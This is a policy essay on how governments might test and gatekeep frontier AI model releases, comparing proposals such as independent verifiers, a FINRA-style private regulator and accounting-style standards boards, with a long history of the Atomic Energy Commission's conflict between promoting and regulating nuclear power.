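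The clearinghouse's weakness is that joining would be voluntary, and the developer most in need of a strict auditor has the least reason to join unless customers or insurers insist on it. The FRONTIER Act makes assessment compulsory but lets developers choose their assessor. Congress could combine the strengths of both by requiring the largest developers to undergo assessment and having a clearinghouse assign the IVO. The July bill already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, similar to Gujarat's repeat measurements. But whoever assigns the auditors also gains some power over the companies, so a federal clearinghouse would need protection from a president who wanted a harsh auditor for one company and a gentle one for another.

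### Findings that nobody acts on

A tester that can't enforce its recommendations can be right and still have no effect. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended changes to the door, but the FAA accepted the manufacturer's promise to make improvements instead of issuing a binding order. In March 1974 a cargo door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

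Congress gave the NTSB more independence rather than the FAA's powers, and required the Transportation Secretary to answer its recommendations. The Secretary now has 90 days to reply in writing and must give reasons for refusing. The regulator still decides, but if a finding is ignored, the record shows who ignored it. An AI law could impose the same duty, and could require the gatekeeper to reply before a release when the laboratory has reported a serious danger.

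The July bill has part of this. A developer must tell its IVO within 14 days of receiving a report how it is responding to the recommended repairs. The IVO has another seven days to give its opinion of that response, and a redacted version of the report becomes public within 30 days. A developer that withholds access or skips these steps risks a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill leaves the deadline for the repairs themselves to later regulations. Until then, a company with a serious but not imminent problem could describe its plans on time, receive a poor opinion and keep selling the model.

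The British institute has managed without any such procedure because developers have had their own reasons to fix what it finds. A jailbreak embarrasses a company, and repairing it seldom costs much. Developers would be less willing to act voluntarily on a finding that called for a six-month delay, so a country would need a gatekeeper as well as a tester for such cases.

### The cost of a handover

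Separate bodies take longer to act. Under the July bill's emergency procedure, the IVO has up to three days to refer an imminent danger, and the Secretary must then consult, decide and write an order. In June 2026, Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic came within about a day of Amazon's tip. A three-day delay could matter if thousands of people were downloading a dangerous open-weight model, though three days is the maximum and the IVO must act as soon as practicable.

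In routine cases, the July bill's exchanges take about a month, but the developer loses nothing because the model stays on sale. Under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, which also relies on IVOs, a similar exchange before approval could delay a release. A developer would then have good reason to involve the IVO while still training the model.

Follow-up questions may take more time than the formal steps. A gatekeeper who reads that Heron broke into 31 networks may want to know whether any of them resembled a hospital's. A laboratory in the gatekeeper's own agency could answer that the same afternoon. A separate laboratory could be nearly as quick if the law let the gatekeeper request further tests, as the July bill lets the Under Secretary do. The laboratory alone would still decide how to run the tests and what to report.

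## The case against a government gatekeeper

The gatekeeper in all these plans is a government official, however the plans divide the work between the gatekeeper and a laboratory. Some critics think that dividing the work differently doesn't solve the problem, because no executive body should routinely decide who may use a model.

Opponents of a government gatekeeper disagree about the alternative. Free-market think tanks would mostly leave the choice to developers and their customers, within limits set by Congress. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts oversight but wants written standards and auditors that the White House doesn't control. Others favour a private regulator that the AI industry pays for and the government supervises, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers.

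### Free-market objections

Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, responds to the June order in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*. He praises the administration for rejecting formal licensing, but worries that selecting trusted partners could turn cooperation on cybersecurity into "industrial policy by another name". He also argues that the government is not a neutral judge of AI safety, because it funds, buys and regulates AI and puts it to military use. If the armed forces want Heron, the government has an interest in the outcome of the access decision, and moving promotion to another department would not remove that interest.

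In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that the present system is in some respects worse than the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. He thinks FDA-style approval is too heavy-handed for a technology that moves this fast, but notes that the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks and that Congress oversees it. In June, he writes, the government acted against Anthropic on verbal evidence, with no reported expert-led evaluation, and the company had to negotiate its way out in private. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

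The delays to Fable and GPT-5.6 each lasted less than three weeks, while a drug review often takes most of a year. The uncertainty probably did more harm than the delays. Any business that had built a product on Fable lost access to the model overnight, and developers planning a launch can't rule out the same treatment.

Anthropic had let officials test Fable before launch, so the June episode shows that cooperating gave the company little protection. It doesn't establish Londoño's further conclusion that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation.

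He is also quoted in the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026) asking whether victims could still sue a developer if the developer made a false safety claim and the government cleared the model anyway. If courts treated clearance as a defence, a gatekeeper would weaken one of the main pressures on companies to be careful.

### What early access is worth

Suppose sixty companies protect hospital networks, all of them could make good use of Heron, and officials give twenty of them a month's head start. The twenty find out which of their clients' systems Heron can break into, and they repair those systems. Then they offer the other forty companies' clients a service that nobody else can match yet. A hospital that signs a three-year contract that month will not be looking for a supplier when Heron goes on general sale. The laboratory tested Heron honestly, and perhaps all twenty companies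 deserved their places, but the officials have still moved business from the other forty companies to those twenty. Holding a model back has a similar effect among developers, since rival developers can sign up customers during a month's delay to Heron.

The power to choose is also politically valuable to the officials who hold it, even if they never ask for anything in return. A company that hopes to be on the next list has a reason to praise the administration's policies, or to keep quiet about the ones it dislikes, if it suspects this might affect its chances. Even a scrupulous official can't dispel that suspicion while the criteria are secret.

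The advantage comes from the choice itself, so separating the tester from the gatekeeper or ending a dual mandate would not solve this problem. Clear rules would help more. The government could publish its criteria and admit every company that met them, or draw lots if there were too many. It could name the partners once the model was on sale to everyone, when the list would no longer help anyone trying to steal early access. Officials would still have to decide whether hospitals come before banks, but they would do so openly, before they knew which companies would benefit.

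### Evidence of favouritism

So far there is evidence of opportunities for favouritism, but hardly any of favouritism itself. The law firm Steptoe notes that the list of organisations that got GPT-5.6 Sol early is not public and that nobody can apply to join it. Officials cleared Mythos for about 100 American companies in late June, according to a Semafor report cited in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access*. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that the title of trusted partner has no established criteria, so outsiders can't assess whether an organisation deserves it. Nolan reported that only a handful of companies were present when officials presented the August framework. Smaller developers fear that it will entrench those companies.

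Some of the largest companies can also reach the president directly. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, describes how Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, joined David Sacks in lobbying Trump not to sign an earlier order on testing. This shows influence, though defeating the order would have spared Meta's competitors too. Trump also speaks of companies in personal terms. According to Fortune (2026), he told CNBC a few weeks before the June controls that Anthropic was "shaping up" and that he thought they would get along.

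Nobody has shown that a company got onto a list, or was left off one, for political reasons. Officials also held back a model from OpenAI, which had no public quarrel with the Pentagon comparable to Anthropic's, and this counts against the simplest suspicion about June, that they were retaliating against Anthropic. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the controls on Fable were "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (Steptoe). But the lack of proof is only weakly reassuring, because nobody outside the process can see who applied, who got in and why.

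### When developers choose their own early users

If officials don't pick the early users, developers will, and they have their own commercial conflicts of interest. The company behind Heron would want to please its investors and largest customers, win new customers and keep the model away from competitors. A county hospital, or the volunteers who maintain widely used free software, might need Heron more but have less to offer the company. The company could also rush a release to beat a rival, or keep a model exclusive for longer than safety requires because exclusivity makes it more desirable.

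Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos, including governments. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist quoted in The Week's *AI*, described Britain's AI Security Institute as the only government agency that Anthropic trusted with the model. A private company was therefore deciding which states could examine a tool that might be used against their networks.

A market liberal can answer that companies favour good customers all the time, and that a firm turned away by one developer can go to another but can't choose another government. This argument is convincing when several comparable models are on sale. It is much less convincing in the months when one developer is ahead, which is when early access is worth most.

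The government could also write the rules for early access and leave developers to apply them, with an outside auditor checking the lists. OpenAI's public positions are compatible with this arrangement. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules. But when OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request, it said that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

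### Gadinis's standards and auditors

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled a 1930s precedent and held that the president may dismiss a federal trade commissioner over policy, despite a law that limited such dismissals. Wilf-Townsend (2026) concludes in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* that an independent federal AI agency is no longer an option.

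Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues from the same ruling that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. A new AI regulator would too, he says, whatever its founding law said. CAISI's reported move towards the White House fits his prediction, though the centre never had much legal independence.

Gadinis thinks AI companies have already built most of what a regulator would demand of them. They publish which capabilities would stop a launch, and they let some outsiders test models early. Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 cases through its internal review of sensitive uses since 2019, and in one it refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But the companies lack an independent check that they follow their own procedures. He doesn't trust corporate structure to provide one,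 because OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to restrain its chief executive and collapsed when it tried.

His remedy comes from accounting. In 1973 the profession set up an international committee to write accounting standards, and for about 25 years it was run as a club. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. A new board took over in 2001. Its members worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has had a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. The United States uses a separate private board, and NTIA's *Financial Assurance* explains that the SEC recognises that board's standards if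 it meets criteria set by law.

For Heron, a board of this kind might set the required tests and safeguards and specify which test results must delay a launch. Auditors would check that the company had complied, and the company would not need an official's approval for the release.

A president has less to gain from a veto over a board's membership than from a veto over each model. But the accounting committee became independent only because a government agency had the power to refuse its rules, and an agency with the same power over an AI board's rules would answer to the president. Audits also miss problems, as they did for years at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. And accountants were standardising long-established practices, while the methods for testing frontier models are still changing.

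### A FINRA for AI

FINRA is a private body that writes rules for brokers, inspects them and punishes those who break the rules. Brokers must join and fund it. The SEC supervises FINRA, and a broker can appeal FINRA's decisions to the SEC and then to a federal court.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed something similar for AI. Days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Accounts differ on whether the body would report to the SEC or to a Treasury official. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that a draft executive order then circulated within the administration but got no further.

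Under Google's version, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first but would later become a condition of selling in the United States. The body would then be a gatekeeper too, although a private one. So although Google and CEI both distrust government offices, their proposals have less in common than that suggests.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, sees the private board as the main attraction after *Slaughter*, because the president couldn't dismiss its members. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas would also give independent governors a majority, and each of them would need the support of most industry governors and most independent ones to join the board. A levy on companies that provide computing power would pay for the body, so that no single developer could use its fees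 as leverage.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, think a FINRA-style body could be reasonable, but only if its founders settle several things at the start:

- Money from outside the industry pays for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers pay for shared testing tools.
- Institutions with a record of public service run the evaluations. One suggestion is to pair RAND, which has long done classified research, with the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on civil rights.
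- Developers promise funding and access to their models together, for several years, including models they use only internally.
- Certificates cover a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a test of one version soon goes out of date.
- Allied governments and public interest groups have seats.

A body built this way would resemble FINRA less than its name suggests, since FINRA is a single organization that writes rules, inspects and punishes, using its members' money. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), also written for Cato, proposes dividing the work further, with a separate private evaluator for each danger. The one for hacking would be under CISA and the one for biology under the health department.

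His reasons are partly constitutional. Congress can't give a private body coercive power without government supervision, but the more closely an agency supervises that body, the more it functions as a slow federal regulator. Morgan (2026) identifies the Constitution as the problem in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*.

### FINRA's record

American securities law at first largely left exchanges and brokers to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the 1930s, said the government would keep a shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it. Frazier recounts that by 1975 self-regulators had fallen short of investors' needs in enough ways that Congress gave the SEC wider powers to review and change their rules.

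Capture remained a problem. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market. Many dealers had kept the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide at investors' expense, and the SEC found that dealers had too much influence over the association. Public governors hold a majority on FINRA's board partly in response to such failures. Nguyen and colleagues report a continuing worry about "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift as a result.

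FINRA doesn't always go easy on its members, and it has also been accused of treating them too harshly. It tried to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through an expedited process, and in 2024 a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not do so before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA's record shows that self-regulation needed a strong public supervisor.

An AI version of FINRA would probably be easier to capture than FINRA itself. Member firms pay for FINRA, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* notes, but it has so many that no single broker matters much to it. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so one of them could matter a great deal to its regulator. Thomas expects rivalry to help, since each developer wants the others to face scrutiny. That should work for rules that hurt some companies more than others, but not for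 a rule they would all like to avoid.

### Threats that need classified knowledge

A test that shows Heron breaking into a power company's network may also produce a working method of attack. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA inspection has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. A private body holding test results like these for every leading model would be a prime target for spies. A tester without access to intelligence might not know which attacks hostile states are already attempting.

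Their solution is a small, security-cleared group within the intelligence agencies, which would use its knowledge of threats to improve the tests but would not write them. The results would come in three versions, with ratings for the public, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for the government. They want this settled before the first secret finding, because secrecy tends to spread where nobody has defined its limits. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* cites a possible early sign of this, the news days after the June order that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

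Classified knowledge is therefore a good reason for government to help design tests and interpret the results, but a much weaker reason for officials to approve each hospital on a list of early users.

### What government could still do in an emergency

CEI accepts efforts to strengthen cybersecurity as legitimate, and wants Congress to deliberate carefully before going further. Londoño wants a statute that covers only significant risks and puts checks on the officials who use it, and he values public reasons and a chance to appeal. If criminals were using Heron against hospitals, such a law could let the Commerce Department restrict the model, but the department would have to explain why. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he later called the September accord "in many ways a positive step." However, the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation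 work?* (2026) expects voluntary commitments to need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

A standards board like the one Gadinis admires can't switch off a model. In an emergency, the government would have to rely on its existing powers, including the export controls it used in June. His plan would therefore work better alongside a law like the one Londoño wants.

Supporters of a FINRA for AI would give the strongest powers to the agency that supervises it. Thomas would let that agency suspend a model after release or impose large fines for major violations. Frazier would have a federal agency make any decision to suspend a model, or at least review it promptly before it took effect. Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* proposes the same division of powers for licensed verifiers. The council proposal deals mainly with how the government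 would learn of the danger.

Under most of these plans, officials who answer to the president would still decide in an emergency. If those officials could call any powerful new model an emergency, they would soon be routine gatekeepers again. That would be harder if their orders lapsed unless the government made a fresh finding, as in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

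## Did promotion weaken safety decisions at the Atomic Energy Commission?

From 1954 until 1975, companies in the United States needed a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run a nuclear reactor. The AEC was also supposed to help the industry grow, and it tried to persuade companies to build reactors. This goal affected its safety work. Four disputes suggest that the effect was clearer in the research the AEC paid for and the facts it published than in the licences it granted.

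Much of the detailed history comes from historians employed by the NRC, the AEC's successor as regulator. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992) says that the NRC gave Walker all the relevant documents and placed no restrictions on his conclusions. The NRC's historians often defend the AEC, and their defense is more credible because, even without restrictions, they might be expected to be hard on their employer's predecessor.

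### From a government monopoly to a dual mandate

Congress created the AEC in 1946 to run the country's atomic programme, above all its weapons, under civilian control. The Atomic Energy Act of that year gave the government ownership of all fissionable material and did not allow private nuclear power. According to Walker, the AEC had about 6,700 employees in 1952, and its contractors had about 135,000.

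In 1954 Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let companies build and own reactors, mostly because officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first. Commissioner Thomas Murray had spoken of a "nuclear power race" the year before. The Act, which some writers now recommend as a model for AI, directed the AEC both to "encourage widespread participation" in the peaceful uses of atomic energy and to protect the public from radiation. The AEC also kept its weapons work. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that these duties proved incompatible in a single agency.

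In January 1955 the AEC offered to do research for companies at its national laboratories, subsidise their own research and waive the charges for borrowed fuel for seven years. Utilities would pay to build the plants. AEC officials knew that a serious accident could destroy the young industry, so they considered safety necessary for its growth. But they also worried about too much regulation. Commissioner Willard Libby said that year that the great danger was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

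### Who promoted and who regulated

The president appointed five commissioners, who headed the AEC and decided by majority vote. Under them, a general manager ran the staff. His Reactor Development division did research and helped companies with new designs, while his Civilian Application division, led by Harold Price, reviewed those companies' licence applications. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, gave a separate opinion on each reactor.

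Price's reviewers had no research capability of their own and relied on the applicant, the outside advisers and Reactor Development for most of their information (Mazuzan and Walker, *Controlling the Atom*, 1984). So much of their evidence came from colleagues whose job was to make reactors succeed.

The AEC gradually separated regulation from promotion. In the autumn of 1956 the commissioners began to hold separate meetings for regulatory business. In March 1961 they took the regulatory staff away from the general manager and put them under Price, as director of regulation, who reported directly to the commissioners, so the officials who promoted reactors could no longer give orders to the officials who reviewed them. In 1962 Congress let the AEC use licensing boards to hear individual cases.

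This internal separation had two large gaps. The same five commissioners still oversaw both promotion and regulation, and could settle any conflict between them in private. Safety research also stayed on the promotional side, so the director of regulation could ask for an experiment but could not order or pay for one.

### The Fermi reactor permit

In January 1956 a consortium led by the utility Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, designed to produce at least as much nuclear fuel as it used. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. Two months earlier, a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted within about two seconds during a test. The AEC planned a larger experimental breeder, but it would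 not run until 1959, too late to serve as a prototype.

On 6 June the outside advisers told the AEC that there was "insufficient information" to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. They wanted experiments to show that its core would not melt, and that the building would hold if it did. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor and one of the advisers, added in a letter that new technologies always bring surprises, often in "matters of apparently trivial detail". But he thought the advisers should take the most cautious view of the hazard and leave the commissioners to decide how much risk to accept.

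Price's staff agreed with the advisers about the known problems but were more hopeful that the company and the AEC could solve them before the plant started. They recommended a permit to build, with a separate decision on operation to follow. The commissioners approved the permit by three to one in early August. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

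Promotion clearly influenced that vote, because Vance gave the programme's schedule as a reason. In June, while the agency was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had also told a congressional committee that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August. Walker and Wellock conclude that AEC officials found it easier to assume that safety questions would resolve themselves than that companies would build reactors.

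However, the commission did not simply override its experts when it issued the permit. Its own regulatory staff had recommended it. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the advisers, told his colleagues afterwards that the commission had not gone against their advice, and called the outcome "temporarily a happy solution". Some of the permit's fiercest critics also wanted to promote nuclear power. Senator Clinton Anderson and Representative Chet Holifield, who led the attack on the permit, wanted the government to build six reactors itself because they thought private companies were moving too slowly. Their bill had failed in the House days before the commission voted on the permit. Murray, who dissented in that vote, was the only commissioner who had supported the bill.

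The AEC's handling of the advisers' letter is harder to defend. It refused to give the letter to the governor of Michigan, and would give it to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, only with a request to keep it confidential. Yet Mazuzan and Walker found that Price had given the company a copy in mid-June. The AEC released the letter in October and conceded that its request to the committee had been a mistake. An agency may need to discuss a design frankly with its builder, but here the AEC withheld safety objections from the state where the reactor would operate after sharing them with the builder.

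Congress responded in 1957 by giving the advisory committee a basis in law, making its reports on licence applications public and requiring a hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to an insurance bill it badly wanted.

Three trade unions challenged the permit. The AEC held a hearing and reaffirmed its decision in 1959, but a federal appeals court then set the permit aside, as *Atomic Energy Law*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, recounts. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the AEC could allow construction first and make its definitive safety finding when the company applied to operate the plant. Justice William Douglas dissented, writing that once a company had spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant".

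The court ruled on what the law allowed and did not judge whether the AEC had been wise. In October 1966, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium in the finished reactor and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt and the containment held. The accident was the kind of surprise Brooks had described, but the outcome also gives some support to the staff's confidence in the containment building.

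### The WASH-740 accident study

Private insurers would cover a reactor for at most $60 million, and manufacturers threatened to leave the business unless the government covered more. But in 1956 Holifield argued that if "hardheaded insurance companies" would not take the full risk, the public should not take it either, and that the government should first build reactors at isolated sites.

The AEC asked its Brookhaven laboratory to estimate for Congress how much harm a reactor accident could do. The laboratory considered a hypothetical reactor about 30 miles from a large city. In its worst case, half of the radioactive material in the core escaped in unfavourable weather, causing up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The AEC published the results in March 1957 as WASH-740. It stressed that such an accident was extremely unlikely, though nobody had a sound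 method for calculating the odds.

In August Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would add $500 million to the insurers' $60 million. The total was 8 percent of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case. Walker and Wellock write that Anderson had chosen the $500 million figure "rather arbitrarily" because he did not want to give the industry a blank cheque. They think the act was meant largely to promote the industry, although it also protected victims.

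In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published a frightening estimate of how many people a reactor accident could kill, even though it was promoting nuclear power. It may have done so out of honesty, but the figures also helped its case by showing why companies needed federal insurance. Its incentives changed in 1964, when Brookhaven began to update the study before Congress considered renewing the insurance law. Utilities now wanted much larger reactors, and the new work suggested that a worst-case accident might kill as many as 45,000 people, about thirteen times the earlier figure.

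The AEC did not publish the update. In June 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the Joint Committee that an accident could do substantially more damage than the 1957 report had estimated, but was less likely. He gave no casualty figures. The working papers became public only in 1973, after opponents of nuclear power demanded them. They show officials and industry representatives discussing how publication would affect public confidence.

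The AEC had a respectable scientific objection to the update, but it had published the 1957 study despite the same weakness. Both studies had to assume that the safety systems failed and could not estimate how often that would happen, so readers might mistake an extreme case for a forecast. The difference in treatment is good evidence that promotion affected disclosure. It is weaker evidence that promotion affected safety, since regulators inside the AEC knew the results and could act on them.

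### Environmental review and Calvert Cliffs

In the 1960s, nuclear plants released more waste heat into rivers and lakes than coal plants did. Critics asked the AEC to make utilities protect fish and water quality. The AEC replied that the law let it regulate only radiation, and the Justice Department and federal courts agreed. But when members of Congress proposed widening its powers, the AEC opposed the change unless coal and oil plants had to meet the same conditions. It feared that nuclear power would otherwise be at a competitive disadvantage. A regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power would have had much less reason to worry about that.

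The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC interpreted this duty narrowly. It would rely on other agencies' assessments, and its licensing boards would consider environmental questions only if a participant in a case raised them. It also postponed these reviews until March 1971.

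Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant, then under construction in Maryland, sued the AEC, and in July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the agency. The judges wrote that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the National Environmental Policy Act made "a mockery of the Act". The ruling required the AEC to weigh environmental costs itself in each case, even when nobody objected.

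Safety experts disagreed less here than over the Fermi reactor, because the dispute was about legal duty and workload. AEC officials thought that nuclear plants were cleaner than coal plants and that existing rules already covered their main discharges. The regulatory staff already had more applications than they could handle. Any overworked regulator might have resisted a vague new duty for those reasons. But Walker and Wellock identify fear of unwarranted licensing delays as the most important reason, and that fear is harder to separate from promotion. An agency that only regulated might also have disliked delay, since applicants complain about it, but it would not have been trying to win a market for nuclear power.

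### Emergency cooling

The fourth dispute concerned what would happen if a large pipe broke and the reactor lost its cooling water. Even after a reactor shuts down, its fuel produces enough heat to melt. Engineers had long relied on the containment building to stop radioactive material from escaping. In October 1967 a task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert, reported that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the containment. Protection now depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which was supposed to flood the core with water before it melted.

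The AEC had little experimental evidence that these systems would work. It had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s, but weak management, design changes and reduced funding delayed the project. The AEC also took money from this project and other safety research on existing reactors and spent it on the fast breeder, which Seaborg called "a priority national goal". The outside advisers and the regulatory staff complained, without success.

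Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, believed that careful design and construction would do more for safety than experiments on what happened after a pipe broke. That was a defensible engineering view, but his division was responsible for both the breeder reactor and the safety research, and the regulators had no budget to act on a different view. This is the strongest evidence in the AEC's record that promotion weakened safety work.

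In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran a small test. They heated a model core nine inches long, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept about 90 percent of the emergency water from reaching the core, and it ran out through the break. The test showed that the engineers' calculations had missed something, but it did not prove that real systems would fail, because a real core was 12 feet long and the plumbing differed.

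The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. Utilities were demanding faster licences, and Seaborg was asking Nixon to support the breeder. In June 1971 the commissioners published interim criteria for emergency cooling before their own task force had finished studying the problem. The criteria would require some plants to run at lower temperatures and so produce less power. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics, called them vague, and scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts.

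Two regulatory staff members, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned their superiors that the computer predictions were not a sound basis for licensing. Public hearings began in January 1972 and took up 135 days over a year and a half. Philip Rittenhouse of the Oak Ridge laboratory testified that many of his fellow specialists were also unconvinced by the predictions. The final rule made changes that Walker and Wellock describe as small but important, including lowering the maximum permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

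The staff who wrote the interim criteria expected to settle the technical questions soon and did not think existing designs were fundamentally flawed, and they may have been right. Rosen, Colmar and the superiors who disagreed with them were all regulators, so the dispute was not simply between safety staff and promoters. But Victor Gilinsky, who worked at the AEC and later became an NRC commissioner, told an audience that the AEC's leaders thought the safety regulators were a hindrance to the breeder and pushed them down, according to Energy Central. His account fits the research budget better than the cooling criteria, which restricted the power of reactors that companies had already built.

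### Schlesinger's referee and the break-up

James Schlesinger, an economist from the White House budget office, succeeded Seaborg in the summer of 1971. He persuaded his colleagues not to appeal against the Calvert Cliffs ruling. In October he told industry members at a meeting in Florida not to expect the AEC to "fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". He said the agency had been justified in protecting the industry while nuclear power was getting started, but should now act mainly as a referee.

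Schlesinger changed the AEC's tone, which pleased some environmentalists, but removing its duty to promote nuclear power would have taken a new law, and the old disputes continued. The AEC had announced a plan to bury radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine before it had thoroughly studied the geology, and in 1972 it had to abandon the plan. Schlesinger left early in 1973. That year his successor, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division, twelve years after the AEC had separated the regulatory staff.

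By then critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, but the energy crisis did as much as their criticism to break up the agency. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants, and presumably license them faster. Both utilities that wanted quicker permits and opponents who wanted stricter ones could therefore support a separate regulator.

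Congress also wanted to develop other sources of energy. The government had divided its energy research among several departments, and its largest and best-equipped energy agency specialised in nuclear power. The stated aims of the Senate version of the bill were to bring this research together and improve nuclear regulation. Its supporters hoped that the AEC's laboratories could also work on coal, solar and geothermal energy. In the act, Congress declared that separating licensing from the AEC's other functions was in the public interest.

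President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. Holifield sponsored it, according to a White House memo from that day (Cole, 1974, *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510*). He had first called for separating regulation from promotion 18 years earlier, over the Fermi permit. The act abolished the AEC, created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to regulate, and moved the laboratories, research and weapons work to the new Energy Research and Development Administration. Both new agencies opened on 19 January 1975, and the research agency became part of the Energy Department in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

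In a 2014 blog post by its historian, the NRC described the break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission as a separation of "the regulator from the promoter" (NRC 2014). That is accurate, but it covers only part of what Congress intended. The break-up shows that the dual mandate had become politically indefensible, but it doesn't prove that the mandate had caused every decision people complained about.

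### What else could explain the AEC's decisions

In the 1950s nobody had long experience of how steel behaved inside a power reactor or of how much radiation a large accident would release. McCullough told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". An agency responsible only for safety would have had to make the same judgement on the same evidence, though it might have waited longer and would have had a stronger reason to pay for better evidence.

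A surge in reactor orders made matters worse: utilities ordered four in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many were designed to produce 800 megawatts or more, although operating experience was limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about half while its licensing and inspection work grew roughly sevenfold, and the average review of a construction permit lengthened from about one year to more than 18 months. Those delays are hard to reconcile with the idea that the AEC approved reactors without scrutiny, but the agency had helped create the boom that overwhelmed its reviewers.

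The AEC's secrecy came partly from the weapons programme. Officials who had spent years protecting atomic secrets also treated ordinary safety advice as confidential. The historian Brian Balogh argues in *Chain Reaction* (1991) that many of the doubts that later turned the public against nuclear power began among specialists inside the government's programme, who first debated them in private. On this view, the AEC had critics, but outsiders had little way to hear them.

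The Joint Committee was supposed to provide outside scrutiny, and it had unusual power to do so. Its 18 members came from both houses of Congress, controlled nearly all legislation on atomic energy and had a legal right to full information from the AEC. But the committee also wanted reactors built, and it often pressed the agency to move faster. Even an AEC with no duty to promote atomic energy would have faced that pressure. Still, the committee made the Fermi dispute public and forced the AEC to license reactors more openly. An overseer that favored the technology could therefore still provide useful scrutiny when its members disagreed with the agency about how to promote it.

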